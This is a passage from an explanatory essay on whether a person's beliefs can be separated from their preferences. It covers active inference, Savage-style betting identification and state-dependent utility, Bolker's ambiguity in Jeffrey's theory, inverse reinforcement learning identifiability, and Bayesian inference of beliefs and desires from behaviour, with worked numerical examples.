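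Other versions of the mathematics support them. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), the prior over states comes from perception, and the modeller adds a separate prior for the goal. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) turns planning into a single inference problem but still has to add a preference prior to the agent's model of the world.

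C does follow the evidence in one case. In the framework of *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), having no preference about something amounts to liking whatever the agent predicts will happen. If an agent doesn't care whether it rains, its "preferred" chance of rain is its forecast, so C changes whenever evidence changes the forecast. But the agent has no preference about rain in this case, so the evidence isn't changing a preference.

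The optimistic version does without desires, but it struggles to explain how people learn what is worth wanting. The version with explicit preferences avoids this problem by giving up the claim that predictions are all there is. Yon and colleagues suggested in 2020 that models with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions might restore the distinction between beliefs and desires, but they thought nobody had yet taken that step.

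### One algorithm or two?

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, objects that revising a prediction and changing the world are different problems for a learner. If someone expects a ball to bounce and it doesn't, she has seen what she should have predicted. But if she tells a joke to cheer up a friend and it doesn't work, she can't see what she should have said instead, so she has to try things and find out how well they work. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for the two problems, even if one equation covers both.

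*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) accepts that perception and action are almost always implemented separately. But they are parts of one brain and affect each other, since people look at things in order to act and their actions change what they see. This is a good reason to study them together as well. It doesn't show that predictions and preferences are the same kind of state.

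In December 2024, Byrnes added the simpler objection that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. He thinks this is incompatible with the foundations of active inference. It is a serious problem for the optimistic version, but the version with explicit preferences can represent both cases. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can have a C of 0.99 for winning and a predicted probability of one in ten million, while someone going to the dentist can have a low C for pain and a high predicted probability of it.

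The reply predates this addition by Byrnes, so it doesn't address the point directly. It does claim that goals are "just beliefs about the future", meaning prior preferences. But it also says that it is most coherent to treat these preferences as assumptions of active inference, rather than expect the free energy principle to explain where they come from. On this view, a gardener who wants rain but forecasts a dry week has two "beliefs" about next week's rain, and a new weather report should change only the forecast.

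## Do a person's choices reveal separate beliefs and preferences?

Someone who sees the first café walker pass the side street can't tell whether she doubts that the near café is open or doesn't much like its coffee. The obvious way to find out is to watch her make more choices. Economists say that data identify a hidden quantity if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. In the twentieth century, Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage each described a way to identify a person's probabilities and utilities from her choices among bets.

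### Reading a probability off a bet

In an essay published in 1931, Ramsey started with an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. Suppose she would rather have a bicycle than a kettle, and a stranger is about to toss a coin. She doesn't mind whether she gets the bicycle on heads and the kettle on tails, or the other way round. If she thought one side more likely, she would want the bicycle on that side, so her credence in heads must be 1/2.

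We can now use the coin to measure utility. We set the utility of the kettle at 0 and the bicycle at 1. If she is indifferent between a radio and a coin toss for the bicycle or the kettle, the radio has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between a tent and a coin toss for the bicycle or the radio, the tent has a utility of 0.75. With these utilities we can measure her credence in anything else. Suppose she is indifferent between the tent and a bet that gives her the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and the kettle if it doesn't. Then P(rain) × 1 + (1 − P(rain)) × 0 = 0.75, so her credence in rain is 0.75.

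In Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), an act gives a person some prize in each possible state of the world. If she prefers an act that pays £100 if it rains to one that pays £100 if there is a train strike, Savage takes her to think rain is more likely. Two of his conditions on her preferences matter here. If she prefers a bicycle to a kettle outright, she must also prefer it as the prize for any event she thinks possible. And which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. Savage proved that if she meets all his conditions, she acts as if she were maximising expected utility, with a single set of probabilities and with utilities that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

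The probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same to her in every state. If the prize for a bet on rain is a bicycle, and she would hardly ride it in the rain, her bet understates how likely she thinks rain is. Savage's conditions don't guarantee that a prize has the same value in every state. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a convention with no implications for what anyone chooses.

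### The same choices from different beliefs

To see what happens without the assumption, take any other probabilities Q that are above 0 wherever P is. In each state s, multiply the utility of every prize by P(s)/Q(s). The expected utility of every act stays the same, because Q(s) cancels:

Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] × u(prize in s) = Σ P(s) × u(prize in s)

The first walker's credence that the near café is open is 0.5, so P = (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an observer says her credence is 0.8, so Q = (0.8, 0.2). To predict the same choices, he has to multiply her utilities by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the near café is open and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it is closed.

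| | Original | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence that the near café is open | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Near café, if it is open | 8 | 5 |
| Near café, if it is closed | 0 | 0 |
| Far café, when the near one is open | 5 | 3.125 |
| Far café, when the near one is closed | 5 | 12.5 |
| Expected utility of trying the near café | 4 | 4 |
| Expected utility of the far café | 5 | 5 |

The rescaled column describes a woman who is fairly sure that the near café is open, and who enjoys her coffee at the far one four times as much when the near one is shut. She makes the same choice as the original walker here, and would do so between any other pair of acts.

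New evidence doesn't distinguish the original walker from the rescaled one either. If a friend phones from inside the near café, the original walker compares 8 with 5 and the rescaled one compares 5 with 3.125, so both go in. With weaker evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies both sets of credences by the same likelihoods, so the two walkers still rank the acts the same way. The phone call did distinguish the original pair of walkers, but only because we assumed that the far café was worth 5 to both whether or not the near one was open.

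### Mr Smith and his wife

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. In his example, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and somebody wants to learn from Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Savage admitted the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) considers four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. In each case, £x is worth x to him if she lives.

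| Mr Smith if she dies | Worth of £x to him then | What his bets suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More cautious | √x | No consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| Ascetic, and would rather have less money | −x | Her death is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated, and indifferent to money | The same for every x | Her death has a probability of 0 |
| Downhearted, and enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | Her death has a probability of 1/3, when he thinks it is 1/2 |

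The cautious and ascetic husbands violate Savage's conditions. Suppose the cautious one has a credence of 0.5 that she is dead and 0.1 that she will be home by Friday. With £100 at stake, he would rather bet on Friday, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. With £9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. This violates the condition about the size of the prize. But Baccelli points out that becoming more cautious after a bereavement isn't irrational. The condition is needed to measure his beliefs by this method, and it isn't a test of whether they make sense.

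The devastated and downhearted husbands are more worrying, because they meet all of Savage's conditions and his method gives the wrong answer with no sign of the error. Unless we add the assumption about prizes, the choices of a person who meets the conditions show only that he has a credence above 0 in any event for which he cares what he gets if it happens.

Savage replied that Mr Smith's prizes should be described as outcomes such as "£50 and my wife is alive", rather than as sums of money, so that their value no longer depends on anything else. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires people to compare acts that give the same prize in every state. Mr Smith would then have to judge how much he would like an act that gives him "£50 and my wife is alive" even if she dies.

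### What counts as the same prize?

Even with money, it isn't obvious which prizes stay constant. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that the probability an observer infers depends on which prizes he treats as constant. The following example fills in a two-currency case that Baccelli outlines. A trader is betting on a referendum. A crown will be worth one dollar if Yes wins and two dollars if No wins. She doesn't care whether a bet pays her a dollar if Yes wins or a dollar if No wins, so an observer who treats dollars as constant infers that she thinks the results equally likely. But she would want two crowns on Yes in exchange for one crown on No, so an observer who treats crowns as constant infers that she thinks No is twice as likely as Yes, with a probability of 2/3.

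These observers agree about every choice she makes, since anyone can restate a bet in crowns as a bet in dollars. If dollars would buy her the same pleasures whoever wins, 1/2 is the better description of her belief. But prices in both currencies might depend on who wins, and then neither currency would have a constant value to her. Asking her which currency she usually thinks in wouldn't show whether either one does.

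### The ambiguity in Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his argument about desire and belief, doesn't divide the world into states and prizes. Probability P and desirability V both attach to propositions, so "it rains and I have the bicycle" can have whatever value the person gives it. This avoids the assumption about constant prizes, but it leaves an ambiguity of its own. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that the same preferences also fit

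P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true:

- ad − bc > 0
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every X with a probability above 0
- cV(T) + d = 1

The last two conditions keep the new probabilities positive and make them add up to 1. The first ensures that V′ rises whenever V rises, so the order of preference doesn't change. The new desirabilities also average correctly, because multiplying the two formulas gives P′(X)V′(X) = aP(X)V(X) + bP(X), and both terms on the right add up when we combine propositions that exclude each other.

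Suppose the organiser of a village fête thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and gives sun a value of 1 and rain a value of −1. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the factor cV + d is 1.5 for sun and 0.5 for rain.

| | Sun | Rain | Sun or rain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| V | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| P′ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| V′ | 0.67 | −2 | 0 |

Under both descriptions, she prefers sun to no news, and no news to rain. Under one, she is undecided about the weather, while under the other she thinks sun is more likely than rain, but would enjoy sun a bit less and mind rain twice as much.

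This ambiguity is narrower than the one in Savage's theory, where the observer can choose any probabilities that are above 0 in the right places. Once we fix the value of T at 0, only c affects the probabilities, however many propositions there are. If c is positive, good news becomes more likely and bad news less likely, in proportion to how good or bad it is, and news with a value of 0 keeps its old probability. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things could get, c has to be 0, because otherwise cV + d would be negative for some proposition. The probabilities are then unique. However, no finite set of choices could show that a person's desires are unlimited in both directions.

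### Giving the agent some influence

The café walkers only bet on whether the near café is open. Suppose instead that the first walker could decide whether it opens. With her original utilities, she would open it and get 8 instead of 5. With the rescaled utilities, she would shut it and get 12.5 from coffee at the far café instead of 5 at the near one.

In 1961 the economist Jacques Drèze proposed that a person's influence over which state occurs could be used to identify their beliefs. Economists call this influence moral hazard and usually regard it as a nuisance. For example, an archer who stands to win £100 if he misses will miss, so his bets reveal little about how good he thinks his aim is. But such influence also gives the observer less freedom to rescale the person's probabilities and utilities while still fitting the same choices.

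To see why, write r for the number by which the observer multiplies each of the walker's probabilities. In the café table, r is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for open and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for closed. The new probabilities have to add up to 1:

0.5 × r(open) + 0.5 × r(closed) = 1

Many pairs satisfy this equation, including 1.6 and 0.4. But suppose the walker can also ring the owner, at no cost to herself, and raise the chance that the café is open to 0.8. She will do this when she has a bet that pays if it is open. A second equation must then hold as well:

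0.8 × r(open) + 0.2 × r(closed) = 1

Now 1.6 and 0.4 don't work, because they give 1.36. Only 1 and 1 satisfy both equations, so the observer can't rescale at all. Baccelli proves more generally that if there are n states, and the person's different bets lead her to bring about n linearly independent sets of probabilities (none is a weighted sum of the others), then her beliefs are identified. The proof assumes that the multiplier for a state doesn't change from one bet to the next. If it could, the observer could rescale each bet separately.

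Drèze and his co-author Aldo Rustichini claimed that it was enough for the agent to believe she could influence every state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives a counterexample. In a concrete version, a manager is filling a post for which there are three candidates. She can make Bob's appointment as likely as she wants. If he doesn't get the post, her boss will choose between Ann and Cat, and she thinks he is equally likely to choose either. So Ann and Cat each have some probability p, and Bob has 1 − 2p. The manager can influence all three probabilities by changing p. But an observer can halve Ann's probability, multiply Cat's by 1.5 and leave Bob's alone, and the total is still 1 whatever p is:

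0.5p + 1.5p + (1 − 2p) = 1

He then has to double her utilities if Ann is appointed and multiply them by 2/3 if Cat is. No choice she makes will be inconsistent with his account, because she has no way to favour Ann over Cat.

Baccelli also doubts that Drèze's method recovers the right beliefs even when it works. It yields the probability that the café is open if she rings the owner and the probability if she doesn't. Somebody who wants her opinion on whether to walk there needs a single probability that doesn't depend on what she does. And the method can't help with events that nobody involved can influence, such as whether Mr Smith's wife survives or what the weather will be.

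Karni and David Schmeidler avoid this problem by asking people to imagine different probabilities. They would ask Mr Smith, for example, to compare two lotteries with stated odds, one of which gives a 70 per cent chance of "£50 and she lives" and a 30 per cent chance of "£50 and she dies". Because the odds are stated, his answers don't depend on his own credences, and they show what money is worth to him in each case. The observer can then divide these utilities out of his ordinary bets to find his credences. This works for the downhearted husband, but nobody can actually offer Mr Smith such a lottery, so the data are no longer choices. In 2015, Baccelli argued that any complete solution would have to go beyond choices in some such way.

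### A bet on something else

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, uses ordinary bets but changes what they are about. Suppose a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If he recovers, she loses $10,000, and if he doesn't, she gains $90,000. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence that he will recover is 0.9, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she might value money much more if he were well enough to enjoy it with her.

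Suppose the patient is entered in a trial of a new drug without knowing it. The bettor is told that he had an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. We ask her to make two bets on which it was, one that counts only if he recovers and another that counts only if he doesn't. Each bet pays out in only one state of his health, and within that state a dollar is worth the same to her whether she wins on the drug or on the placebo. Her bets therefore reveal her conditional credences, say a probability of 0.8 that he got the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't.

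Let r be her credence that he will recover, now that he is in the trial. Her overall credence that he got the drug must be 0.5, so:

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 0.25. But the trial has made her more hopeful, and we want her credence from before it. Because she thinks the placebo makes no difference, this equals her credence that he will recover if he got the placebo. The probability that he recovers and got the placebo is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the probability that he got the placebo is 0.5. Her original credence was therefore 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, not 0.9. Given the insurance policy, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

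The method relies on four conditions:

1. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had.
2. Some outcome of the trial, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
3. She accepts the announced odds of 50 per cent.
4. She thinks the treatment and his recovery are connected.

Only the last of these can be tested with bets, and only if the first is true. If the drug had unpleasant side effects, the first would be false. The third also matters a good deal, because if she privately thought the doctors had a 60 per cent chance of giving him the drug, the same answers would imply that r = 0.5 and that her original credence was 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

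Tsakas replies that researchers can look for a proxy that suits the case. If the trial is unsuitable, they could use a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery, or a forecast from a doctor who is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. He compares this with instrumental variables in econometrics, where a researcher also replaces one assumption with another that is easier to defend. This seems an improvement, because it is much more plausible that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took than that she values money equally whether or not he can walk. But the new assumption is still about what she wants, and someone who rejects it can rescale her utilities again.

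### People who don't have a single probability

All the rescaling so far assumes that the person has one probability for each event, but many people don't seem to. A woman asked how likely she is to be injured next year might only be willing to say between 1 and 5 per cent. Decision theorists model such a person with a set of probabilities. In one common model, she judges each act by whichever probability in the set makes it look worst.

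Baccelli noticed that this has the same mathematical form as moral hazard. The cautious woman uses different probabilities for different acts, just as the walker who can ring the owner does, so the same equations limit how an observer can rescale. This holds even if she has no influence over whether she is injured, so Drèze's claim that beliefs can be identified only when the agent has some influence is false outside expected utility theory.

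Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, proves a more general result for "dual-self" models, in which the agent behaves as though an optimistic self picked a set of probabilities and a pessimistic self then picked the worst one from that set. The agent's choices identify both her probabilities and her utilities in each state if her uncertainty is full-dimensional, which roughly means that she is unsure of the relative likelihood of any two states that matter to her.

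Suppose, as an extreme case, that a woman with £20,000 thinks any probability of injury from 0 to 1 is possible, and always assumes the worst. An insurance contract is then only as good to her as the worse of its two outcomes, so she buys cover until they are equally good. If she stops when she would have £26,000 if injured and £19,000 if healthy, those two outcomes are worth the same to her. An observer who multiplied her utilities by different amounts in the two states would make the outcomes unequal, and could no longer explain why she stopped there.

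Mononen calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case", because it disappears as soon as the person has any full-dimensional uncertainty. This is true when the data are unlimited and exact, but if a person comes close to expected utility, her beliefs may be identified in theory and still be almost impossible to measure. Suppose she considers only probabilities of injury from 0.49 to 0.51. Up to the point where the outcomes are equally good, she weighs utility with an injury against utility without one at 51 to 49, and beyond that point at 49 to 51. The observer has to detect this small jump in her real purchases, which may also depend on the salesman and on how tired she was.

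Baccelli raises the separate worry that a set of probabilities derived from someone's choices may reflect how much she dislikes uncertainty as well as what she believes. The woman who acts as if injury were certain may just be very careful. So even if the set is unique, it may not represent her beliefs alone.

### Is there a fact about which description is right?

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) reports an older view among theorists that this is not really a problem. On that view, assuming that a prize has the same value in every state is a convenient way to represent a person's preferences, like choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit. The resulting probabilities may differ from her actual beliefs, but they predict her choices among acts equally well.

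Baccelli notes that a theorist who only wants such predictions could even do without probabilities and utilities. The theorist needs only their product for each prize in each state. For the café walker, these products are 4 for the near café and 2.5 for the far one if the near café is open, and 0 and 2.5 if it is closed. They are the same in both columns of the table, and adding them up for each café is enough to predict what she does. On this approach, her choices provide no reason to separate her state into beliefs and preferences.

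One reason to factorise anyway is that separate probabilities and utilities usually take fewer numbers than a list of their products. A rescaled description also needs a multiplier for each state, so the shortest description is the one in which each prize has the same value in every state. But for the downhearted Mr Smith, that description gives his wife's death a probability of 1/3, when he thinks it is 1/2. Baccelli also finds the appeal to simplicity weak because economists who study health insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

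Tsakas thinks that people have actual beliefs, and that we often want to know them for purposes other than predicting their bets. An investor who consults a property expert about house prices wants to know what he believes so that she can combine his probabilities with her own utilities when she makes her decision. It matters a great deal to her whether his credence in a crash is 0.5 or 0.8. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants people to stop smoking and has to know whether smokers underrate the risks or just find it hard to stop.

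These examples show that the distinction would be useful, but not that it always describes a real difference. Someone who agrees with Thoma that preferences and probabilities redescribe choices could say that the investor is asking for something that the expert's bets don't contain. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, accepts that bets don't reveal true probabilities. He thinks the idea of a true probability makes sense only if we take it as basic and rely on what people tell us. Tsakas allows that his theorem would also suit readers who doubt that there are actual beliefs, since they could define a person's belief as the probability his method identifies.

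Beliefs should also fit the evidence, so an observer can consider what evidence a person has as well as how they bet. Suppose the downhearted Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows that half of the last thousand patients died in this operation. If an observer says that his credence in his wife's death is 1/3, they have to explain why it differs from the death rate in a record he knows and trusts. It is easier to explain his bets by saying that his credence is 1/2 and that money would mean half as much to him if she died. But this assumes that Mr Smith interprets the record sensibly, which his bets can't confirm. If he couldn't bear to think about his wife dying, his credence might really be 1/3, and he would make the same bets if money would mean as much to him as ever after her death.

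## Can behaviour over time show what someone believes and wants?

The bets in the last section were single choices, but most of what people do is spread over time. A woman walks to the station to catch a train, and takes the train to get to work. An observer who follows her for a year sees thousands of choices, but each depends on both what she wants and what she expects to happen next.

The usual model of such a person has the same parts as the model of Danish car buyers: the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′|s, a) that state s′ comes next, and the discount factor β. Here p stands for what she believes, whether or not she is right. The total value to her of an action is:

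Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′|s, a) × V(s′)

V(s′) is the value to her of being in state s′, which depends on everything she could go on to do from there. Her policy, π(a|s), is the probability that she takes action a in state s. The standard assumption is that this probability is proportional to e to the power of Q, so if one action has a Q that is higher by 2, she takes it e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. V(s) is then the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all the actions open to her, which gives:

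ln π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Economists and computer scientists arrive at the same formulas but explain the randomness in behaviour differently. Rawat and Rust say that economists attribute it to passing wants that the observer can't see, whereas in machine learning the agent usually has a built-in preference for varying what it does.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the rewards behind a policy. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The routes the system recommended were 16 to 24 per cent better on the researchers' measure of quality.

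### Nine unknowns and two numbers

Suppose a man wakes up each day either rested or tired, and either cycles to work or takes the bus. An observer with unlimited data learns two numbers: how often he cycles when rested and how often he cycles when tired. The model has nine unknowns. Four are rewards, one for each way of travelling in each condition. Four are probabilities, his estimates of how likely he is to wake up rested after each of those four combinations. The ninth is his discount factor.

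His choices in each condition show only the difference between the two Q values. If he cycles on 73 per cent of the mornings when he is rested, then Q(cycle) − Q(bus) = ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. He may simply enjoy cycling 1 unit more than taking the bus, or he may enjoy it 1 unit less but think that it helps him sleep. If waking up rested is worth 10 units more to him than waking up tired, and he thinks that cycling raises the chance of waking up rested by 0.4, then a discount factor of 0.5 gives a difference of −1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 1. If he thinks that cycling raises the chance by only 0.25, but his discount factor is 0.8, the difference is again −1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 1. Watching him for longer would make the 73 per cent estimate more precise, but it wouldn't help the observer choose between these explanations.

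Even if the observer knew the man's beliefs and discount factor, he would still have to find four rewards from two numbers. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that whatever value V the observer assigns to each state, exactly one set of rewards fits both V and the policy. The number of undetermined quantities is therefore the number of states, which here is two. The rewards are even less determined if the man always takes the best action and never varies. As Cao and colleagues point out, a constant reward makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever he does.

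### Assuming that people are right about the world

Researchers most often reduce the number of unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the person's beliefs about what follows from her actions match the actual probabilities. The observer can then estimate these probabilities by counting how often each state follows each action. Some newer methods work directly from the recorded sequences of states and actions, without specifying the probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that these methods still rely on rational expectations, although the assumption no longer appears in the equations.

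We can work out exactly what goes wrong when the assumption is false. Rearranging the two formulas above gives the person's real reward in terms of her policy, her values and her beliefs:

real r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − β × (average of V(s′) by her beliefs)

An observer who assumes that her beliefs are true uses the actual probabilities in the last term. By Cao and colleagues' theorem, he is free to keep her values for the states. He then gets:

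fitted r(s, a) = ln π(a|s) + V(s) − β × (average of V(s′) by the actual probabilities)

Subtracting one line from the other leaves:

fitted r = real r + β × (value she expected − value truly to be expected)

So the observer records her whole mistake, discounted by one period, as a liking for the action, or as a dislike if she expected too little.

Suppose a holiday cottage is near a village shop that is shut on Mondays. The guests don't know this, and on their first Monday each thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the shop is open. The walk is a nuisance, with a reward of −2. Reaching an open shop is worth 10, reaching a shut one is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking there therefore has Q = −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 6.1. If staying in is worth 5, walking is 1.1 higher, and about three guests in four will set out.

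An observer who knows that the shop is shut, and assumes that the guests know it too, has to explain why most of them still walk there. Guests expected a value of 9, but the true expected value is 0, so the observer fits a reward of −2 + 0.9 × 9 = 6.1 to the walk and concludes that the guests love walking. If the model keeps the reward for the walk at −2 and allows other rewards only for being in certain places, the observer must conclude that standing outside a shut shop is worth 9 to the guests.

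His model fits the guests' behaviour perfectly until somebody puts a notice in the cottage. He predicts that the notice will make no difference, because in his model the guests already knew. But the notice lowers the value of walking to −2, while staying in is still worth 5, so only about one guest in 1,100 will walk.

A mistake about one's own future behaviour has the same effect. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one period later has a reward of −16, and the benefits, two periods after joining, are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically, here dividing a reward by 2 if it is one period away and by 3 if it is two periods away. Before she joins, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so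 she joins, expecting to exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

If she joined because she expected to exercise, she was wrong about what she would do. When she joined, the rest of the plan seemed to her to be worth −8 + 10 = 2, but what followed was worth 0. An observer who assumes that she foresaw this has to conclude that buying a membership she would never use had a reward of −1 + 2 = 1.

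Skalse and Abate say that extensive work in the behavioural sciences favours hyperbolic discounting as a description of people, whereas most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. They prove that if someone doesn't discount exponentially, her behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about her rewards to work out which policy would be best for her. This limit applies to every algorithm, because the information is missing from the data. In her case it also isn't obvious what "best" means, since her preferences before joining conflict with her preferences afterwards.

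### Rewards that fit equally well

Even when the person's beliefs are all true, different rewards can produce the same behaviour. In 1999, Ng and his colleagues described an important family of them, which they called potential-based reward shaping. Give every state any number h(s), and each time the person moves from s to s′, add β × h(s′) − h(s) to her reward. Over a sequence of moves, what she gains on entering a state she gives back on leaving it:

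[βh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + β[βh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + β²[βh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + … = −h(s₀)

Only the starting state is left, and it is the same whatever she does next, so the additions never change which course of action is best.

Suppose a commuter can take the tram, which gets her to work on time nine days out of ten, or walk, which always gets her there on time. Being on time is worth 10 to her, the walk has a reward of −3, and we ignore discounting. An observer might instead say that she doesn't care about being on time and enjoys the tram more than the walk. This amounts to setting h to 10 for arriving on time and 0 for everything else, which moves the value of punctuality into the journey.

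| | Wants to be on time | Enjoys the journey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for taking the tram | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for walking | −3 | 7 |
| Reward for being on time | 10 | 0 |
| Total value of the tram, normal service | 9 | 9 |
| Total value of walking | 7 | 7 |
| Total value of the tram when it is on time 3 days in 10 | 3 | 9 |

Both descriptions predict that she takes the tram on about 88 per cent of days when the service is normal. If engineering works then make the tram late seven days out of ten, the woman who wants to be on time takes it on about 2 per cent of days, while the woman who enjoys the journey still takes it on about 88 per cent.

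The two descriptions give different predictions when the timetable changes because the observer attached the reward to taking the tram. The reward of 9 is 0.9 × 10, so it depends on the old timetable. If his model had added the 10 only on days when she arrived on time, and subtracted it later, the addition and subtraction would have cancelled under any timetable. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always get a perfect fit by using the logarithm of the person's own choice probabilities as her rewards. The resulting model describes someone who never thinks ahead, and it counts all her expectations about the old surroundings as wants.

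Rawat and Rust mention a simulated four-legged robot that shows the same problem. When its trainers disabled two of its legs, a controller trained to imitate expert movement failed completely. Another method tried to separate the reward from the effects of the robot's surroundings, and the robot learned to crawl using that reward. This method is proven to recover the right reward only when the result of every action is certain and rewards depend only on the state.

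An observer can make some forecasts without knowing which reward is right. If a new footpath made the commuter's walk better by 1, the total value of walking would be 8 under both descriptions, and the predicted shift away from the tram would be the same. But the observer usually does need to know which reward is right to forecast what the commuter will do when the consequences of her actions change.

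Cao and colleagues prove that an observer who watches a person in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine her rewards except for a constant added to all of them. The observer could therefore tell the two descriptions of the commuter apart by watching her during the engineering works. But this assumes she knows about the works. If she hasn't heard, she will keep taking the tram at first because she expects it to be on time, and the observer will conclude that she enjoys the journey.

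Another approach is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. If the observer also knows p and β, the number of unknown rewards exactly equals the number of free numbers in the policy. For example, researchers who studied readers of serial fiction assumed giving up on a story has a reward of 0. Rawat and Rust warn that this kind of assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model will still fit the readers' choices perfectly, but its forecasts may be wrong.

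### The man who turned back

People seem to infer beliefs and wants together all the time. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, modelled how they do this. In their best-known scenario, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are two parking spaces, and the trucks that might be in them are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to buy Korean food.

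Most people who see this conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although there was no Mexican truck anywhere. The model reaches the same conclusion by calculating how likely someone with each possible combination of belief and desire would be to take that path, and then applying Bayes' rule.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that before he sets out, each kind of food is equally likely to be his favourite, and he is equally likely to expect the Lebanese or the Mexican truck round the corner. The last two columns give the probability of each combination after each stage of his walk.

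| Favourite | Expects in the far space | Chance he walks on | Chance he then turns back | After he walks on | After he turns back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean | Either | 0.02 | 1 | 2% | 6% |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.05 | 37% | 6% |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.3 | 0.05 | 12% | 2% |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% | 21% |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.5 | 37% | 64% |

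Once the man has walked past the Korean truck, the observer knows that it probably isn't his favourite, but can't tell which of the other two is. He may want Lebanese food and expect to find it, or want Mexican food and expect to find that. After he turns back, there is about an 86 per cent chance that Mexican food is his favourite, and about a 69 per cent chance that he expected to find the Mexican truck.

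His second choice is so informative because the observer knows what he believed when he made it. He had just looked at the far space, so he knew the Lebanese truck was there, and he still walked away from it. That mostly settles what he wants, which then helps explain why he went to look. The inference assumes that he sees whatever is in plain view, believes what he sees, and didn't change his tastes on the way. The first two assumptions amount to rational expectations about a small part of the world at one moment.

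The model also assumes that people plan rationally, doing what makes sense given their beliefs and goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe call this the principle of rationality in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. Without it, the chances in the table could be anything. The student might have turned back because he remembered leaving his wallet in the office, then stopped for Korean food because he found the wallet in his pocket.

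In two experiments, Baker and colleagues showed people many such paths and found that the model's judgements closely matched the participants'. This is good evidence about how people interpret each other, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are correct, because the student was an animated figure with no beliefs or desires to check them against. To find out whether the method recovers real beliefs and desires, researchers would have to use it on walkers who could say afterwards what they had wanted and expected.

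Some machine systems skip this kind of inference. Rawat and Rust mention ToMnet, a 2018 neural network that learns from the behaviour of many agents to predict what another will do, without recovering an explicit reward function. Someone who wants the student to stay can't work out what to put in the far space tomorrow just from a good prediction that he will turn back.

### Tennis players' beliefs

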